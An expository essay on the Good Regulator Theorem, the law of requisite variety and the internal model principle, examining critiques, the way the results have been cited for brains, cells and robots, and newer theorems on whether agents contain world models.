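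For example, if the exosystem cycles through four states, the controller must cycle through four of its own. The Good Regulator Theorem does not require the regulator to reproduce all four states or their order.

Wonham also argues that error feedback need not be assumed, because it follows from regulation that survives changes in parameters. He supposes that such changes can take the exosystem and the plant through all their possible states while the controller's required next state stays the same. That next state can then depend only on the controller's present state. The supposition is strong, and Wonham calls it crucial.

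### Noise and the missing plant

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, question two of the assumptions behind this kind of result, one of which is that the controller is autonomous. Many controllers only have to keep a variable within a margin, despite noise. For example, a thermostat may have to hold a bath within half a degree of its target while people open the lid at random. The thermostat has to react before the temperature leaves that range, so it is not autonomous while regulation is succeeding, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Harwood makes the related point in *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* that in many real control systems the error becomes small but never reaches zero, so full autonomy is an idealisation.

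The other assumption is that each state of the environment (Baltieri and colleagues' word for the exosystem) corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system once regulation has settled. Wonham includes this in internal stability, but Baltieri and colleagues find it "hard to motivate in practice". Without it, they can prove only that the controller models the full system, including the plant and the controller itself. Their definition requires a model's states to change consistently with those of the system it models, but lets one model state represent several system states.

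In a stable linear loop, this assumption is easier to defend than they suggest. In the water bath, if a and b are fixed, d determines the final values of x and y, wherever they start. The assumption fails if the plant can settle in more than one way. For example, if the heater can stick at a strength of either 1 or 1.1, the same disturbance can lead to x = 0.222 or x = 0.202, so x depends on the heater's condition as well as the disturbance.

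Baltieri and colleagues also prove that one can interpret a controller of this kind as a Bayesian reasoner whose beliefs are sets of possible states. These beliefs change over time, but new observations don't affect them. This is a much simpler model than cognitive scientists usually have in mind.

### The bicycle spring

Thobani accepts that the internal model principle has a stricter criterion for a model than the Good Regulator Theorem, because the match must be one-to-one and the controller must follow a rule of its own. The second requirement more or less repeats the error-feedback assumption, so the principle mainly proves that the match is one-to-one. Thobani argues that things that are plainly not models can still meet this criterion.

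The main example is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, described by its height and by how much that height is about to change. The spring is the controller and the frame is the plant. Regulation counts as perfect when the frame is not moving up or down, which happens exactly when the ground is level. Each change in the ground's height is half the one before, until the change is below 0.1, after which the ground is level. A rise of 0.4 is followed by rises of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and then by level ground.

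The length of the spring corresponds one-to-one to the height of the ground. Since the ground follows a fixed rule, the spring's states do too, so the spring meets the criterion. But the spring does not use this correspondence to predict anything. Its length changes with the ground only because the ground pushes on it, and nobody could predict the terrain by running the spring without the ground.

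Thobani also holds that the example satisfies all four of Wonham's assumptions, which is doubtful. Perfect regulation requires every state in the final set to be good, and the final set includes a state for each state of the exosystem. The states for sloping ground are not good, because the frame is moving. If the exosystem includes only level ground, the assumption holds, but the theorem would then show only that a constant spring length matches a constant height. The spring is therefore a weak counterexample to the theorem. It is a better counterexample to the definition, since the spring matches the ground one-to-one throughout the ride and still isn't a model.

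Thobani considers repairing the criterion by requiring that the exosystem have no causal effect on the controller during perfect regulation. This would exclude the spring but not the integrator, whose only input is the error. Thobani objects that people who cite the principle rarely check for this condition, and that the criterion is too weak even with it.

The second reply uses the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The rock's radioactivity serves as a clock. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. No later wave affects the rock. The time and the rock's position determine whether the present wave is high or low, so one can sort the rock's states into two groups that alternate in step with the waves. Thobani adds that nobody could predict waves this way without an infinitely long list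 of the rock's states, because the clock never repeats.

Harwood retells the story with a clock that records only whether the hour is odd or even. The list then has four entries, and a person could read the waves from the rock, although the rock still does not use the match. Harwood's own example is a pair of accurate clocks in Aberystwyth and Brighton. Each mirrors the other, but moving the hands of one does not affect the other, and neither controls anything.

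Internal stability, as Wonham defines it in 2018, rules out both examples because it requires the system to get back into step from any starting state. The water bath does this, since x returns to 2/9 whatever value someone gives it. A rock carried from the beach to the seabed would stay out of step with the waves, and a clock that someone had reset would also stay out of step. Thobani's summary of internal stability leaves out this requirement. The theorem can therefore exclude accidental matches, but only through an assumption about the loop, because its definition of a model would still admit them.

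Thobani proposes that a real model must make predictions that a controller or a person uses to succeed at a task. The integrator comes closer to meeting this condition than the spring or the rock, because its value determines part of the heater's output, and without it the bath settles 0.2 degrees too warm. But the only prediction one could attribute to it is that the disturbance will stay the same.

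## What have the three results been cited to show, and has it been proved?

Many authors cite these results to support a larger claim, that a brain, an animal or a robot needs a model with which it can predict what will happen next. The 1970 theorem is often cited for this. It is highly regarded, and the Santa Fe Institute's collection *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science* includes the paper, with an introduction by Crutchfield. Ashby's law and the internal model principle have more often been used for narrower purposes.

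### Requisite variety in companies and AI

Stafford Beer, the British founder of management cybernetics, based his theory of organisations partly on Ashby's law. A manager has far fewer possible responses than a company's staff, customers and suppliers have states. Beer therefore looked for ways to filter the variety that reaches the manager and to amplify the manager's responses. This is an argument about capacity, so it stays close to what Ashby proved. But it also depends on Ashby's restriction on repeated outcomes, which a company may not meet. If one returns policy satisfies many kinds of customer, the manager needs less variety than a simple count of states suggests.

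Some writing on AI departs further from the law of requisite variety. In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) treat the law as a feature of the Good Regulator Theorem and take it to require similar amounts of variety in the regulator and the system. In their illustrations, a regulator with three states conforms to the law when it faces a system with six, while a regulator with twenty states facing a system with three shows what they call the destruction of variety. Ashby considered destroying variety the regulator's job, and his counting gives nearly the opposite result. Three responses to six disturbances must leave at least two different outcomes, while twenty responses to three disturbances may leave only one, and the spare responses do no harm.

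### Claims about brains and robots

Thobani collects several passages in which researchers cite the 1970 theorem as proof that internal models are necessary. In a 2013 paper, the psychologist Martin Seligman and three co-authors cite it to argue that the brain needs internal models to regulate its interactions with the environment well. By a model they mean a representation that supports prospection, or forming expectations about the future and simulating possible futures. The theorem's mapping h involves no forecast and can be as simple as a thermostat's two rules.

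The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi cited the Good Regulator Theorem in 2021 for the claim that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. He understood a model as an isomorphism, meaning that its dynamics mirror those of its target. This fits the word "isomorphic" in Conant and Ashby's abstract but not their proof, which doesn't require the dynamics to match. The internal model principle would better support a claim about matching dynamics, though only for the dynamics of the exosystem.

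Christopher Atkeson, in a 2020 paper of advice for new robotics graduate students, cited both results as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. Under the 1970 theorem this is true almost by definition, because a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a deterministic policy that depends on the state is already a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. But a student would probably take the advice to mean that a robot must learn how the world responds to its actions, which neither result shows.

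According to Virgo and colleagues, the theorem has also influenced some work on the free energy principle, Karl Friston's theory that living things act to keep their sensations unsurprising under a model of what causes them. Here too, applying a result about one kind of model to another kind requires an argument. Baltieri and colleagues find it unclear whether the Bayesian models of cognitive science have any formal relation to the internal models of control theory.

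The engineer Pieter Eykhoff, of Eindhoven University of Technology, made a similar claim in a 1994 article that borrowed the 1970 paper's title. He argued that control requires a model of the process under control, and supported this with examples of optimal control schemes. Such examples can show that a model of the plant is useful, but not that every controller needs one. The integral controller in the water bath, for instance, holds the temperature exactly without containing the values of a or b.

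### Integrators in living cells

People who cite the internal model principle tend to stay closer to its proofs. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022) write in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* that engineers use it to guide controller design, while biologists and neuroscientists use it to decide what to look for in systems they did not design.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, for example, swims towards nutrients by reacting to changes in their concentration. If the concentration rises and then stays constant, the activity of a signalling protein eventually returns to its usual level. A constant input has no lasting effect, which suggests that the cell contains an integrator. The integrator is the methylation of a receptor, a set of chemical tags that the cell adds and removes.

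Francis and Wonham's theory does not fit cells well, because a cell has no clear division between controller and plant and rarely behaves linearly. In 2003 Eduardo Sontag, who co-wrote the review, proved a version that assumes neither linearity nor a clear division and does not require robustness. Instead, the output must register sudden changes in the input, which excludes a system whose output never changes. Under some further technical conditions, a change of variables then reveals an internal model whose only input is the system's output.

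A circuit that is common in cells shows how well hidden this model can be. An input u promotes both an output y and a second substance x, and x in turn suppresses y. With every constant set to 1, the equations are

dx/dt = u − x and dy/dt = u/x − y.

For any constant u, x settles at u and y settles at 1. There is no integrator in sight. But let z = y − ln x. Then

dz/dt = (u/x − y) − (u − x)/x = 1 − y,

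so z adds up the error in y. If u doubles from 1 to 2, y rises for a while and returns to 1, and z ends up lower by ln 2, or about 0.69. The internal model is a combination of two concentrations, and a biologist who looked for a separate component would not find one.

Bioengineers have also built integrators into *E. coli*. In one design, the cell makes one kind of molecule at a constant rate and another at a rate set by the output, and the two destroy each other in pairs. The difference between their amounts then changes only when the output is off target.

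Bin and colleagues are less cautious about brains. When monkeys follow a target along a complex but regular path, their eyes lag by only 2 to 20 milliseconds, compared with 80 to 100 after an unpredictable jump. This is good evidence of prediction, but Bin and colleagues also state that if a nervous system can track such paths predictively, the principle "proves" that it contains a copy of the exosystem. The theorems assume that the error goes to exactly zero and that either robustness or Sontag's conditions hold, and a short lag establishes none of these. Experiments are better evidence for internal models in the brain than the theorem is. Astronauts in orbit still expect objects to fall and mistime their attempts to intercept them, as one would expect if the brain had a built-in model of gravity. Bin and colleagues do distinguish such models of the environment from the brain's models of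 its own body, which correspond to the plant and which they place outside the principle.

### How the results became merged

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* follows the communication theorist Klaus Krippendorff in presenting the 1970 Good Regulator Theorem as a "stronger version" of the law of requisite variety. On this account, a regulator that can confine a system's fluctuations must have enough variety and must also be, or have, a homomorphic representation of the system, which preserves its structure but may merge states. But the theorem does not imply the law, and it describes only the simplest optimal regulators.

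Other authors merge the 1970 theorem with the internal model principle. Wikipedia has described the principle as the theorem restricted to differential equations, and Virgo and colleagues write that control theory took up Conant and Ashby's idea under the name "internal model principle". Bin and colleagues also place the principle's origin in biological cybernetics, but they cite neither Ashby nor Conant in their 106 references.

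Wonham's 2018 account traces internal models to different sources. It starts with research on feedback at Bell Telephone Laboratories, followed by Otto Smith, whose 1958 book put an internal model into a predictive controller twelve years before the Good Regulator Theorem. For the general idea, Wonham quotes Mark Twain, Thomas Hobbes and the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 that the nervous system models external events. The account does not mention Conant or Ashby. It is a short note with seven references, so it cannot rule out that they influenced work in the 1970s, but it suggests that engineers arrived at internal models independently.

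The mathematics doesn't support the merger either. Restricting the 1970 theorem to differential equations would still yield only a function from states to actions, with no integrator or oscillator. Thobani points out that Wonham's assumption of internal stability already makes the controller's state a function of the exosystem's state, which is close to what the 1970 theorem concludes. Wonham therefore starts from roughly the theorem's conclusion and proves a different result.

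### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

Several newer theorems come closer to the broad reading. Virgo and colleagues began with the difficulty that research on artificial life has produced many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Their theorem covers such agents by redefining what it means to have a model.

In their setting, an agent's state determines its action. The environment then changes and produces a sensor reading, which updates the agent's state. An observer chooses a good set, the set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment. The agent counts as a good regulator if some part of the good set is closed, meaning that a system that starts there never leaves. They call this part a regulating set.

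Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when its heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below and "warm" at 20 or above, and the thermostat turns the heater on after a cold reading and off after a warm one. Temperatures from 18 to 21 are good. The joint states (on, 18), (on, 19), (off, 20) and (off, 21) form a regulating set. From (on, 19), for example, the room warms to 20, the sensor reads "warm", and the heater goes off, so the next state is (off, 20).

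An observer can derive beliefs from this set. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 18 or 19, and when the heater is off, it "believes" that the temperature is 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasoner's would. If the temperature is 18 or 19 and the heater is on, the next temperature must be 19 or 20. A cold reading leaves only 19, which agrees with the belief for "on", and a warm reading leaves only 20, which agrees with the belief for "off". The new belief may be less precise than the evidence supports, because the definition allows an agent to forget details.

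Virgo and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic agent and environment that change in steps, a regulating set exists exactly when an observer can ascribe to the agent beliefs that update consistently and never include a state outside the goal. The proof is short because the belief ascribed to each agent state is just the list of environment states paired with it in the regulating set.

The theorem therefore applies to every good regulator, without assuming that the regulator is optimal or simple. But the rule that heating adds one degree appears only in the observer's reasoning. The beliefs are not unique either, because the states (on, 19) and (off, 20) form a smaller regulating set that gives the same thermostat more precise beliefs. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and regard a model as part of a stance that an observer may take towards a system.

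Virgo and colleagues give a doorstop as their extreme example. It has only one state, so its beliefs can never change, yet an observer can ascribe to it a model of an arbitrarily complicated environment. They call such a model trivial. Conant and Ashby had concluded that designing a regulator means building a model first, but Virgo and colleagues say their own theorem doesn't justify this conclusion.

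### Simpler output as evidence of a model

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, looks for the model in the regulator itself. The measure is algorithmic information, in which K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. The information that a world W and a regulator R share is

M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R),

the number of bits saved by describing them together. Ruffini counts R as containing a model of W if M is positive. Regulation succeeds if it makes the world's output simpler, and Δ is the number of bits by which K of the output falls when the regulator is switched on.

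Ruffini assumes that shorter programs are more probable in advance. The theorem then limits the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the output x:

P(W,R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. If Δ is 30 bits and M is 10, the probability is at most about a millionth of C. Ruffini concludes that the more a regulator simplifies the output, the less probable it is that regulator and world share little information.

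The proof starts from the probability of a pair producing x, which is about 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)). It then uses the definition of M to replace K(W,R) with K(W) + K(R) − M. The world produces the unregulated output without help, so K(W) must be at least about as large as K of that output. This gives the bound with an extra factor of 2^(−K(R)), which Ruffini drops because it is never more than 1.

Dropping this factor affects the conclusion. A regulator can't share more information than it contains, so M is at most about K(R). With the factor restored, the bound is about 2^(−Δ) at best, however large M is. This penalty applies to every pair that explains both outputs, so it gives no reason to prefer pairs that share a lot of information.

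Ruffini's result favours shared information when K(W) and K(R) are fixed, as the paper notes, but a large Δ alone is not strong evidence that a regulator contains a model. For example, a machine might print a fixed string of a million random bits unless someone holds down a switch, which makes it print zeros. A regulator that always holds down the switch achieves a Δ of nearly a million bits, but it works blindly, like the hand brake, and is a very short program that shares almost no information with the machine.

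Ruffini also regards both this framework and the 1970 theorem as more general than the internal model principle, because they concern the plant and the exosystem together. An on/off thermostat that lets the temperature cycle within a band has no integrator and never reaches exactly zero error, but it still counts as a regulator in Ruffini's sense. The two frameworks do cover more systems. Ruffini also calls the principle a special case, but it would then have to follow from the more general result, and shared information does not imply an exact copy of the exosystem's dynamics. Elsewhere Ruffini calls the two approaches complementary, which is more accurate.

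### Agents with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result closer to the broad reading, for agents that can pursue many different goals. Their world model is an estimate of the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state. It therefore describes how the world responds to the agent, which the mapping h and the integrator do not.

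They recover these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that an action succeeds with an unknown probability p. An experimenter asks the agent to bring about either of two results: that the action succeeds at most k times in a series of attempts, or that it succeeds more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the more probable result, so the value of k at which its choice switches reveals p approximately. The error is at most

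√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the greatest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for n = 101 and 0.024 for n = 1,001.

The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent must also see the state fully and choose without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed these last two conditions and reduced the range of goals the agent must handle. For agents that randomise, the theorem requires δ to be below one half.

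As in Wentworth's repair, the agent must have the information because its tasks vary. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover a useful model from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate results. The theorem doesn't cover a thermostat with a single fixed goal either. For the agents it does cover, the theorem shows that someone could extract a model by questioning them, but it doesn't show that they consult one when they act.
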